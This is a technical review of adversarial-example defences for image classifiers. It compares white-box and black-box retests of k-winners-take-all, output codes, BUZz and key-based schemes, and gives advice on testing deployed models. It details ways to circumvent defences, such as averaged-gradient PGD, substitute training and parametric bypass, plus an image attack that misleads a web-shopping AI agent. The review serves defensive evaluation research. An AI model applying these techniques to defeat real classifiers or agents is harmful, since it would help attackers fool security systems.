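### The white-box retest

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented k-winners-take-all and twelve other defences, using full knowledge of each one. Almost all of the designers had already run adaptive attacks of their own. The new attacks reduced most of the networks to the accuracy of a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers before publication, and all but one group, which did not reply, accepted that the attacks worked.

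Breaking these defences needed no new techniques. Designers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the designers had tried, and stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

Mahmood and colleagues report that the attack on k-winners-take-all ran PGD for 400 steps and used averaging to estimate the gradient better. The defence's designers had used 40 steps and no averaging.

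The three-neuron example shows why averaging helps the attacker. If t is the first neuron's lead over the second, the output is about 3 when t is positive and about −2 when it is negative, so the slope at t = 0.01 doesn't show that closing the gap would help. The attacker can instead add random shifts between −0.05 and 0.05 to t and average the outputs. At t = 0.01, 40% of the shifts put the second neuron ahead, and the average is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. At t = 0, half of them do, and the average is 0.5. The averaged output falls steadily as the gap closes, so the attacker can follow its slope.

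The designers' argument against BPDA doesn't apply to an attacker who averages the whole network's output, because that attacker doesn't need a smooth substitute for any layer. The designers also say that training works despite the jumps because it adds up the loss over many pictures. An attacker can do much the same with many slightly altered copies of one picture.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily make a k-winners-take-all network robust. The designers trained theirs on images from an eight-step PGD attack. If the activation function keeps that attack from finding strong adversarial images, the network trains on weak ones and doesn't learn to resist strong ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, and they list k-winners-take-all among three examples. The network's true robustness could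 therefore have fallen despite the apparent gain of 7.1 points.

### Nine defences attacked without their weights

A defence that fails against an attacker who has the model's weights might still stop one who doesn't. Mahmood and colleagues tested this for nine defences, four of which Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked. Mahmood's team used five adaptive black-box attackers, which start with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures and train a small ordinary network on labels obtained from the target. A sixth attacker has all the training pictures with their original labels and never queries the target.

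Each attacker ran untargeted and targeted versions of six attacks on the substitute. Earlier tests had also used four of these, namely FGSM, PGD, the momentum attack and C&W. The other two were the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start, and EAD, a relative of C&W. Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training so that any gain would come from the defence itself.

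They measured the gain of defence i as

Aᵢ = Dᵢ − V,

where Dᵢ is the share of adversarial images that the defended network classifies correctly and V is the share for the undefended network under the same attack. The table gives the gains against the untargeted momentum attack when the attacker has all the training pictures. The undefended network classified 25.9% of the images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Where a defence has several settings, the table uses the one with the largest gain on each dataset.

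| Defence | How it works | Gain, CIFAR-10 | Gain, Fashion-MNIST | Change in clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer zones (BUZz) | Several classifiers, each with its own secret image transformation, must agree; otherwise the system refuses to answer | +66.7 | +80.9 | −17.1 |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise to copies of the picture and checks how the scores shift | +31.9 | +2.4 | −21.4 |
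| Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) | Applies a random series of image transformations | +18.4 | +30.6 | −17.7 |
| Feature distillation | Compresses the picture with a modified form of JPEG | +13.8 | −4.3 | −21.5 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture with an autoencoder | +8.4 | +7.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution classifier | Classifies the spread of outputs over many randomly resized copies | −1.0 | −1.1 | −9.6 |
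| Error-correcting output codes | Gives each class a string of bits | −3.0 | +7.4 | −3.7 |
| Diverse ensemble (ADP) | Trains three networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes | −11.2 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest activations | −12.4 | −4.8 | −5.3 |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points, which Mahmood and colleagues call marginal. The exceptions were BUZz and the Odds defence on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. The two defences the researchers class as architecture changes, k-winners-take-all and the output codes, were in the lower half of the table.

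No defence could have reached the 25-point threshold against eight of the twelve attack versions on CIFAR-10. A gain can't exceed 100 − V, and against those attacks the undefended network already classified at least 77.7% of the images correctly. Passing the threshold also doesn't make a network safe. BaRT gained 30.6 points on Fashion-MNIST but still misclassified more than half of the adversarial images.

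The gain also mixes robustness with clean accuracy. With ten transformations, BaRT lost 40.5 points on CIFAR-10 under untargeted C&W, an attack that hardly affected the undefended network. Almost all of that loss came from BaRT's clean accuracy, which fell by 44.1 points at this setting.

Adding the undefended score back to the gains shows how each network performed as the attacker got more data. These results are again for the untargeted momentum attack on CIFAR-10.

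| Correct, % | No queries, all the data | 1% of the data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.4 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 25.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 38.5 | 77.5 | 33.9 | 18.5 | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Error-correcting output codes | 38.1 | 93.3 | 41.4 | 28.1 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Diverse ensemble | 38.5 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 22.7 | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| BUZz, eight classifiers | 89.2 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 92.6 |

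The first column compares the networks on the same adversarial images. The undefended network and the three modified ones score within half a point of each other, so none of the three changes gave visible protection.

Xiao and colleagues reported a 44-point transfer gain for k-winners-take-all against PGD, but when Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD without queries, the gain was 2.8 points on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The two tests used different substitute and target networks, and the images from VGG-19 were much more damaging to an undefended network. It is unclear which of these differences mattered, but the large gain doesn't hold for every ordinary substitute.

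### Why some defences scored below no defence

Mahmood and colleagues say that k-winners-take-all did about as well as the undefended network or slightly worse. That understates the gap in their CIFAR-10 results. When the attacker had at least a quarter of the data, the defended network did 12 to 26 points worse than the undefended one against the momentum attack, and up to 28 points worse against PGD.

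Mahmood and colleagues attribute the k-winners-take-all network's 28-point deficit against the undefended ResNet-56 to a mismatch in software. They built the k-winners-take-all network in PyTorch, where its clean accuracy was 87.5%, and the undefended network in Keras, where its clean accuracy was 92.8%. But a five-point difference in clean accuracy is too small to account for the deficit. The diverse ensemble did up to 23 points worse than the undefended network, although it used the same Keras ResNet-56 and had a higher clean accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues say they have no adequate explanation for that result.

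The baseline may make the defences look worse than they are. Every gain subtracts the same undefended score, so a poor substitute for the undefended network would lower every gain in that comparison. With half of the data, six of the nine defences scored below the undefended network under the momentum attack, which fits this explanation. A similar pattern at 25% and 75% makes it less likely that one substitute was poor by chance, but that particular undefended network may have been unusually hard to imitate. Training several substitutes for each target, and several undefended networks, would show whether the baseline was at fault.

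The results suggest that k-winners-take-all gave no benefit against this attacker, but they are not good evidence that it makes a network more vulnerable.

At least one set of figures also looks like a mistake. In the Fashion-MNIST test with 25% of the data, the table lists a clean accuracy of about 8% for k-winners-take-all, 85 points below the baseline. The difference is half a point in every other Fashion-MNIST test. The results from the 25% test are best left out.

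The percentages in the adaptive tests are not robust accuracies either. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network correctly classified 98.6% of the untargeted C&W images when the attacker had all the data, but only 92.8% of the clean test set. The attacked images must have been easier than the test set as a whole, most likely because the testers kept only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

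A more serious limit is that the study excluded attacks that rely on queries alone. Mahmood and colleagues argue that gradient masking can defeat score-based attacks and that even slight randomness can defeat label-only ones. The argument about randomness is fair for BaRT, but k-winners-take-all is not random, so a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump would have been an obvious test. Mahmood and colleagues even mention that Tramèr and colleagues had suggested a query-based black-box attack on k-winners-take-all.

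### Error-correcting codes and diverse ensembles

To fool an ordinary classifier, an attacker has to raise one wrong score above the correct one. Error-correcting output codes are meant to make this harder by giving each class a bit string that differs from the others in many positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. If two classes' strings differ in 16 of 32 positions, an output with a few changed bits is still closer to the original class. The design also replaces softmax with a function that reserves more of the output space for uncertain answers, and it uses several separate networks so that their errors are less likely to coincide.

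The argument assumes that the bits are hard to change together, but an attacker who can compute gradients through all the networks can try to change many bits at once. The designers tested the defence with PGD and C&W and ran no black-box tests. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with PGD and a loss written for this defence, and Mahmood and colleagues say the attack greatly reduced its robustness.

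When the attacker lacked the weights, the output codes helped a little on Fashion-MNIST, with an average gain of 6.8 points against the untargeted momentum attack. They helped more when the attacker needed one particular wrong label. When the attacker had 75% of the data, the targeted momentum attack failed on 69.8% of images, compared with 42.3% for the undefended network. This 27.5-point gain exceeds the 25-point threshold, although the summary of seven marginal defences covers only the attacker with all the data. The untargeted version of the same attack left only 18.9% of images correctly classified, so the codes may make it harder to choose the wrong class without making it much harder to cause an error.

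The CIFAR-10 comparison also lacked a properly matched baseline for either of the two architecture changes. Instead of ResNet-56, Mahmood and colleagues used four of the small networks that the designers had supplied.

The diverse ensemble is a closer comparison, since it combines three ResNet-56 networks. Its designers added a term to the training loss that makes the networks give different scores to the wrong classes while still agreeing on the right one. They hoped that an image that fools one network would not fool the others. Mahmood and colleagues chose this defence because such training should interfere with transfer attacks in general. It did not do so in their tests, and Tramèr and colleagues had already found the defence less robust than claimed against a white-box attack run for more iterations.

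| Change | What the designers reported | What the retester had | Retest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | At least 50.7% correct under white-box attack, with adversarial training | Weights and defence | Tramèr and colleagues: PGD with 400 steps and averaged gradients | Circumvented |
| k-winners-take-all | 62.6% correct on images from VGG-19, compared with 18.9% for ReLU | Training data | Mahmood and colleagues: PGD on an ordinary substitute | 48.3%, compared with 45.5% undefended |
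| Error-correcting output codes | Resistance to PGD and C&W; no black-box tests | Weights and defence | Tramèr and colleagues: PGD with a loss written for the defence | Robustness greatly reduced |
| Error-correcting output codes | The same | Training data and the target's labels | Mahmood and colleagues: momentum attack | 22.9%, compared with 25.9% undefended |
| Diverse ensemble | Resistance to several white-box attacks | Weights and defence | Tramèr and colleagues: more iterations | Less robust than claimed |
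| Diverse ensemble | The same | Training data and the target's labels | Mahmood and colleagues: momentum attack | 14.7%, compared with 25.9% undefended |

The black-box results in the table are for CIFAR-10.

### The defences that did better

BUZz was the only defence with a large gain on both datasets. It combines several classifiers with image transformations and a rule for refusing to answer, so it isn't purely an architecture change. With eight classifiers, it was scored as correct on 92.6% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images, well above its clean accuracy of 75.7%. Refusals account for part of this result, because refusing an adversarial image counted as a success, while refusing a clean one counted as an error. Mahmood and colleagues also point out that refusals leave the attacker with fewer labelled images for training the substitute.

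Three of the four people who ran this study had also designed BUZz, and they took the attack's settings from their earlier paper on it, so this was not an independent retest. They disclose the source of the settings, and the results may be sound. However, their attacker used a single ordinary substitute, and someone who knows the design could attack with several matched substitutes, each with its own transformations of the same kind. Until someone tries this, it is fairer to say that BUZz withstood a particular attack than that it held up under an adaptive one.

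Two retests of the Odds defence had very different results. In a black-box test against an attacker with all the training data and the target's labels, the defence gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.4 on Fashion-MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it using full knowledge of the defence.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that input filters protect less when the attacker knows the filter. It tested filters in front of an AI agent that chooses products on web-shop pages. The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64/255, which is clearly visible, so the figures can't be compared with those for CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew the agent's model but not the filter, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker optimized the image through the filter, these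 figures fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. With a diffusion purifier, which adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, the figure fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. With stronger noise, it fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%. The attack averaged only two noise draws per step, and Lin and colleagues describe the results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds.

### How far the failures generalize

The retested defences are not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues considered only papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and every defence they attacked had code that was public or available on request. If they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Mahmood and colleagues also sought a variety of defences, mostly from the same conferences and a leading computer-vision conference.

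It is unclear which way this biases the results. Reviewers had judged most of them sound, so these defences may be better than average. But testers may choose defences that look breakable, and a successful attack is probably easier to publish than a failed one. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against publication bias by reporting on every defence they initially selected, whether or not the attack worked. That all thirteen failed is therefore strong evidence that peer review and a designer's own adaptive attack were poor guarantees of robustness at the time. It doesn't give a failure rate for all modified architectures, especially since only a few of the thirteen changed the network itself.

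Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques behind the failed defences may well improve robustness, but that a designer who claims this needs to support it with a strong adaptive attack. For k-winners-take-all, this would mean at least using the averaged attack both to produce the images for adversarial training and to compare the trained network with an adversarially trained ReLU network.

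## Deciding whether a secret design may count as protection

The people who broke k-winners-take-all had its paper and code. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers may reasonably question whether it needs to plan for attackers who know that much. If nobody outside the company has the weights or knows about the modification, a gray-box test may realistically represent the attackers it will face.

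### The case for planning around a limited attacker

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies usually guard their weights. They expect rate limits to stop most query attacks. That leaves transfer attacks. These require little more than training data, which is often public, and the attacker interacts with the target only when sending the finished image.

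Protection against stronger attackers is also expensive. In a comparison by Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, adversarially trained networks classified 11 to 17 points fewer clean images correctly than undefended ones. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 80.4% to 63.0%, while accuracy under the strongest transfer attack rose from 0% to 36.2%. If every error costs the same and a share q of incoming images is adversarial, the two effects balance when

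17.4 × (1 − q) = 36.2 × q,

which gives q = 0.32. Adversarial training would then pay only if about a third of all images were attacks, and few services see anything like that. The weak point is the assumption about costs. An error that someone causes on purpose, such as a face lock that opens for a stranger, usually does far more harm than an accidental one, so the real break-even point could be much lower.

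The argument for counting secrecy as protection is stronger for weights than for designs. A company can keep its weights in a file that few people can read, but its engineers discuss the architecture, take their knowledge to other employers and perhaps publish it. An attacker who learns the design and has suitable data can train substitute models with the same architecture without seeing the weights.

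### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people know a design for it to stay secret for long, and replacing it takes a lot of work. To replace a classifier's design, the owner would have to invent another modification, retrain the network and repeat every test while the old system stayed exposed.

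A tester can measure how well a network resists attackers who don't know its design, but experiments on the network can't show how long the design will stay secret.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that the principle warns against *depending* on a secret design. It doesn't tell anyone to publish one, and hiding it takes little effort. In the 2026 conference version of their work, Fenaux and colleagues measured how much a defender gains by hiding only whether the model has a defence. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models, with the following average results.

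| Images misclassified, % | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended substitute | 77.4 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended substitute | 25.3 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet, undefended substitute | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, defended substitute | 31.3 | 32.3 |

They then compared an attacker who knows the defender's choice with one who must choose a substitute without knowing it. Knowing the choice gave the attacker an average advantage of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet across the attacks. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the advantage was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

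The table helps explain why the gain is so small. On CIFAR-10, a defended target does better whichever substitute the attacker uses. Defending the model is therefore the sensible choice, and a sensible attacker will assume the defender has made it.

An attacker who can send the target a few images can test whether it is defended. Suppose the attacker sends ten CIFAR-10 images made on an undefended substitute and concludes that the target is undefended if five or more fool it. If each image independently has a 77.4% chance of fooling an undefended target and a 14.8% chance of fooling a defended one, the attacker would be right about 99% of the time.

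Hiding a whole modification can provide much more protection. About 41 points of the defective ResNet-18's apparent protection came from the attacker not knowing the masking rule. This is the best evidence that a secret design can stop attacks, but it is also a good argument for Kerckhoffs's side, because the owner would lose all 41 points as soon as one capable attacker read the paper.

### A secret key is different from a secret design

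A key is a value that the defender draws at random and can change without changing the method. In a defective network, the masking rule is part of the design, and the particular mask could serve as a key. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the key to be secret but not the design, so a gray-box test that follows it may withhold the key and the weights but not the masking rule.

According to *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022), an attacker gets no useful information about a model as long as its key stays secret, and adversarial attacks become ineffective. That would be true of a good cipher, but for a classifier it depends on how the key affects the network's errors.

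### Key-based diversified aggregation

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustification of Deep Net Classifiers by Key Based Diversified Aggregation with Pre-Filtering*, built an architecture around this distinction and cite Kerckhoffs in support. Their attacker knows the architecture and the defence method and has the training data, but lacks the keys and cannot see any intermediate result inside the system. Taran and colleagues say an attacker who could see those results might discover the keys or build a way around them.

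The system classifies a picture in five steps:

1. A filter compares each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 window around it. If the difference is too large, the filter replaces the pixel with the window's mean.
2. The discrete cosine transform rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. The system sorts the strengths of these patterns into four blocks of equal size.
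3. A secret key decides which strengths change sign in one of the blocks. The block with the broadest patterns always stays as it is.
4. The system turns the result back into a picture and passes it to a classifier that was trained with the same key.
5. It adds up the outputs of three, six or nine such classifiers, each with its own key.

The gray-box test used three versions of the C&W attack, each with a different norm, including L0, which counts the changed pixels. The black-box test used OnePixel, an attack that changes one, three or five pixels and uses only the classifier's output. Both tests used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

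| Images misclassified, % | Undefended | Three classifiers | Nine classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-box test: clean images | 21 | 21.2 | 19.4 |
| C&W, L2 | 100 | 22.42 | 21.04 |
| C&W, L0 | 100 | 24.58 | 23.03 |
| C&W, L∞ | 100 | 22.8 | 21.21 |
| Black-box test, VGG16: clean images | 10.7 | 11 | 8.9 |
| OnePixel, one pixel | 58.04 | 11 | 8.7 |
| OnePixel, five pixels | 79.02 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
| Black-box test, ResNet18: clean images | 9.5 | 11.1 | 7.8 |
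| OnePixel, one pixel | 36.96 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| OnePixel, five pixels | 59.74 | 11.7 | 7.8 |

With nine classifiers, the attacks add at most 3.6 points to the clean error, but it's hard to credit this to the keys. Taran and colleagues report no test in which the attacker trains a copy of the system with other keys, though their own assumptions allow this. The 100% error on the undefended classifier suggests that the C&W images were made on that classifier. Mahmood and colleagues showed that C&W images transfer badly even between undefended networks, so a second undefended classifier might have resisted these images nearly as well. Testing this would have been an easy control.

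The filter in step 1 may be a simpler explanation for the OnePixel results. The attack makes a few pixels stand out from their neighbours, and the filter targets such pixels. Testing the filter alone would show whether the keys contribute anything.

The design also has a weakness that an attacker could find without any key. Steps 2 to 4 compute T(x) = W⁻¹PWx, where W is the cosine transform and P flips the signs. T is linear, so T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ). If δ contains only patterns from the block that no key changes, then T(δ) = δ. Every classifier, whatever its key, then receives its usual picture plus the attacker's perturbation. Such a perturbation varies smoothly, so the filter would probably leave most of it in place. An obvious next test would be to train substitutes with random keys and restrict PGD to these smooth patterns.

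### What a real key would need

A useful key needs many possible values. Some defences shuffle the pixels within small blocks of the picture, using the same secret order in every block. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) gives the number of keys as n!, where n is the number of pixels in a block. A 2 × 2 block has only 24 possible orders, while a 4 × 4 block has about 2 × 10¹³.

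Even a very large number of possible keys helps only if a nearly correct key is useless, as it normally is with a cipher. A classifier may work fairly well with a key that is only partly right. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) raises this problem for stolen models, since a thief could improve a guessed key by watching the accuracy or the loss. There are only 120 ways to swap two pixels in a 4 × 4 block. The thief could try them all, keep the best swap and repeat, which might take a few thousand trials instead of 2 × 10¹³.

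*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence called LINAC, which uses a 64-bit key. For each picture, LINAC trains a tiny network to reproduce the colours from the pixel positions, then gives the classifier that network's internal values in place of the picture. The key sets the tiny network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. An attacker couldn't try all of the key's roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ values, so guessing would help only if some wrong keys still gave an accuracy well above 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

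An attacker may not need a key at all. Rusu and colleagues let the attacker have everything else, including the classifier's weights θ, and devised parametric bypass approximation (PBA). The attacker puts a new network h in the place of the secret transformation and trains only h:

min over ψ of the average of L(f_θ(h_ψ(x)), y).

The attacker trains h, a stand-in for the secret step, while the classifier's weights stay frozen, so h has to learn to produce inputs that work with this classifier. The attacker then runs PGD through h and the classifier together. PBA replaces the secret step in both the forward and backward passes. This usually weakens an attack, but h is fitted to the target's own weights.

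PBA broke an existing key-based defence. Rusu and colleagues cite block-wise pixel shuffling as an example of why ideas borrowed from cryptography aren't enough. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) had tested its own block-wise scheme against adaptive attacks that guessed keys, averaged gradients over 30 keys, or trained a substitute with the attacker's own key, and it reported that the defence held. Those attacks all use some key, whereas PBA bypasses the key. PBA also found more adversarial images for LINAC than the other methods did, although LINAC still hindered it. Rusu and colleagues don't claim that LINAC is robust, which is sensible because there is already one new attack against it and more will probably follow.

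Adversarial images that work against one key should fail against another. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) tried to achieve this by building keys into a network's layers. The key sets random scaling factors for the channels and a limit that the layers' outputs must not exceed on training images. If an output later exceeds the limit, a detector raises an alarm.

In Shumailov and colleagues' tests of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the keys helped only a little. On FGSM images with ε = 0.02, the second network was 50.16% accurate without keys and 59.41% accurate when the networks had different keys. With one setting of C&W, accuracy rose from 15.00% without keys to 20.55% with them, but with another it fell slightly, from 12.81% to 11.72%. PGD images made under one key cut accuracy under the other from 93.58% to about 61%, and the detector flagged only 0.3% of them,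 compared with more than 95% of C&W images. The researchers deliberately reported keys with poor detection.

A tester can measure how much a secret key adds by training two substitutes with new weights, one with the target's key and one with a different key, and attacking the target with adversarial examples made on each. The key's contribution is the difference in the target's accuracy between the two attacks. For the random masks of defective networks, that difference was 0.2 points.

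Finally, a key has to be easy to replace. Changing a cipher key takes a fraction of a second. In Taran and colleagues' system, each classifier is trained on images altered with its own key, so replacing nine keys means training nine classifiers. Replacing the keys also does little good if the attacker's old images still fool the new classifiers.

A secret key does not stop a query attack, because the defender's system applies the correct key to every image it receives, including the attacker's. The attacker can therefore use the system's outputs to guide the attack just as they could without a key.

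### How secrets get out

A designer who publishes a gray-box result normally publishes the modification with it. Anyone who reads the paper can then build substitute models with the same modification, and the released code usually supplies the details. Employees and contractors still know an unpublished design, and some of them will leave and take that knowledge with them.

Weights can leak in the same ways, and owners sometimes release them on purpose. A model that ships to users is also open to reverse engineering. Sitawarin and colleagues mention this risk and cite a case in which researchers cracked Google's filter for phishing pages.

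An attacker can also use model extraction, which means training a copy of the model on the original's outputs, as in the adaptive attack by Mahmood and colleagues. The copy doesn't need the same weights to be useful. Suya and colleagues suggest that attackers with some data and pretrained models could use advances in extraction to get better substitutes.

In fingerprinting, an attacker tries to identify the target model from its outputs. Different networks make different mistakes, so the target's outputs on a well-chosen set of images can show which known model it most resembles. Sitawarin and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that an attacker will find the best public substitute, because a published method does this with a limited number of queries.

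Response times can also reveal something about the design. An ensemble of eight networks takes longer than one, and a network that repeats a noisy computation takes longer with each repetition. A fixed mask may not change the timing if the program computes every neuron and then multiplies the masked ones by zero. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants to slow down a chain of several models. The attacker knows the chain's layout and each component's timing and answers, but not the weights. With this knowledge and substitute models, the attack increased computation up to 58 times, compared with 2,407 times for an attacker with the weights. Partial knowledge can therefore do damage, but the study assumes that the attacker can read the timings and doesn't test how well they reveal an unknown architecture.

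An attacker who correctly guesses the type of modification may make transfer attacks considerably more effective without knowing the details. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, switching from undefended to defended substitute models raised the error that attacks added on defended CIFAR-10 models from 2.5 to 8.1 points, even though the substitutes' defences often differed from the target's.

### PubDef and MAPE

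PubDef is a good example of a defence with a narrow, openly stated aim. It changes the training but not the architecture. It assumes an attacker who can use any public model for the same task but cannot train or fine-tune a network or run a query attack. Sitawarin and colleagues train the defended network on PGD images from three or four public models, chosen because they were trained in different ways. They then test it with 11 attacks on each of 24 public models and report the most successful of the 264 combinations.

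| | Clean accuracy, % | Worst public-model attack, % | Same attack test, best adversarially trained network, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet | 78.6 | 63.0 | 36.2 |

These gains are large, and clean accuracy falls by at most about five points. The gains are slightly overstated, because an attacker who could choose the best of the 264 attacks for each image would succeed more often than with any single attack.

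An attacker who has *PubDef*'s weights can use PGD to reduce its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other measures against such attackers. Their slides compare the whole system to layers of Swiss cheese, in which secret weights stop white-box attacks, detection and randomness stop repeated queries, and PubDef stops transfer attacks.

The clean accuracy in the table doesn't include the loss caused by the layer against queries. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of Square Attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to the input raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. With the same noise, the adversarially trained network reached 78.9%, less than one point below PubDef, and an undefended network rose from 0.2% to 66.2%. Much of the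 improvement may therefore come from disrupting the attack's search, so a tester should repeat the attack with averaged answers and more queries.

The limit on training is the harder one to defend, because CIFAR-10 is small and public, and many people can train a network on it. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could probably train a private substitute and get past the defence. Even an attacker who trains nothing could use a PubDef-trained network if someone posts one online, because it would then be a public model.

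*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) places a separate network in front of the classifier to remove adversarial perturbations. They train this network on images made with ten types of classifier, so that it learns to remove more than one kind of perturbation. Their gray-box attacker uses a matched substitute, a copy of the classifier and defence with the same architectures but trained from different initial weights. The results below are for Mini-ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs in a hundred classes, with ε = 8/255. VNIM is an iterative attack built to transfer well.

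| Correct under attack, % | FGSM | BIM | VNIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, images made on the classifier without the filter | 72.64 | 71.45 | 70.16 |
| MAPE, matched substitute | 63.62 | 54.42 | 51.29 |
| MAPE, white-box adaptive attack | 21.98 | 0.11 | 2.34 |
| Adversarial training, matched substitute | 32.27 | 29.22 | 29.04 |
| Adversarial training, white-box adaptive attack | 21.37 | 15.42 | 16.33 |

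Across the five attacks that Liu and colleagues tried, MAPE's accuracy was 51–64% in the gray-box test and 0.1–22% in the white-box test. They call this kind of failure a common problem of black-box defences. Their own comparison supports this, since two similar filters also fell below 0.1% accuracy under at least one adaptive attack.

Whether MAPE is the better choice depends on how likely the weights are to leak. Let p be the probability that an attacker has them. Using the lowest accuracy in each test, MAPE beats adversarial training when

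51.29(1 − p) + 0.11p > 29.04(1 − p) + 15.42p,

which holds for p below 0.59. MAPE also has 16 points more clean accuracy. By this reckoning, an owner with reasonable security should choose it. But the formula treats a leak as bad luck with a single attacker. In practice, one leak can give the weights to every later attacker, and the owner may not notice for months. The measured accuracies are also upper bounds, and an ensemble of matched substitutes would probably lower 51.29%.

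### Three deployments

An owner can fairly count protection that holds against an attacker who knows the design and training procedure, has suitable data, and lacks only secrets the owner can both guard and replace. For most modified architectures, those secrets are the weights and any key. The decision also depends on where the model runs.

| Deployment | Required tests | What a gray-box result is worth |
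|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Adaptive white-box attack, with query and transfer attacks counted image by image | Nothing as protection; useful for finding masked gradients |
| Private model behind a query interface | Public and matched substitutes, substitutes trained on the target's answers, label-only queries, and a white-box test | Real protection until the weights leak |
| Model inside a device | White-box attack on one unit, then transfer to units with other weights or keys | Only as much as the units differ |

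If the owner releases the weights but withholds a key, users can't run the model properly. If the owner keeps the key and offers only a query service, the required tests should include PBA, because the attacker already has everything PBA needs.

A private model should be tested with queries at the service's query limit and well above it, in case the limit fails or the attacker opens many accounts. The attack should start from transferred images, as a real attacker would. The owner should publish the white-box result next to the gray-box one to show how much robustness a leak would remove. It also helps to decide in advance who can read the weights and how quickly a replacement could go into service. If the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the public version is an excellent substitute for the attacker to use, so a test that leaves it out provides very little evidence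 of robustness.

The decision is hardest when the model ships inside a device. Shumailov and colleagues describe a company that uses the same network in a bank vault's security camera and in a cheap home camera. An attacker can't experiment in the vault, but can buy the home camera, make adversarial images on it and use them at the bank. If every unit has the same weights, the tester should assume the attacker knows the design and the weights. A secure chip that hides the weights makes that assumption less certain, but the buyer can still send the chip as many images as it can process. The tester should then run query attacks with no limit on the number of queries and try the resulting images on other units.

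Giving units different keys could help if adversarial images made on one unit rarely fool units with other keys. But a maker that has to train a separate network for each key will probably use far fewer keys than it sells units. If it uses 40 keys equally often, an attacker who buys cameras with ten different keys has a one-in-four chance of owning the vault camera's key. The attacker can also use those ten cameras as a strong ensemble for attacking cameras with the other 30 keys, so the transfer test should use images made on several units at once.
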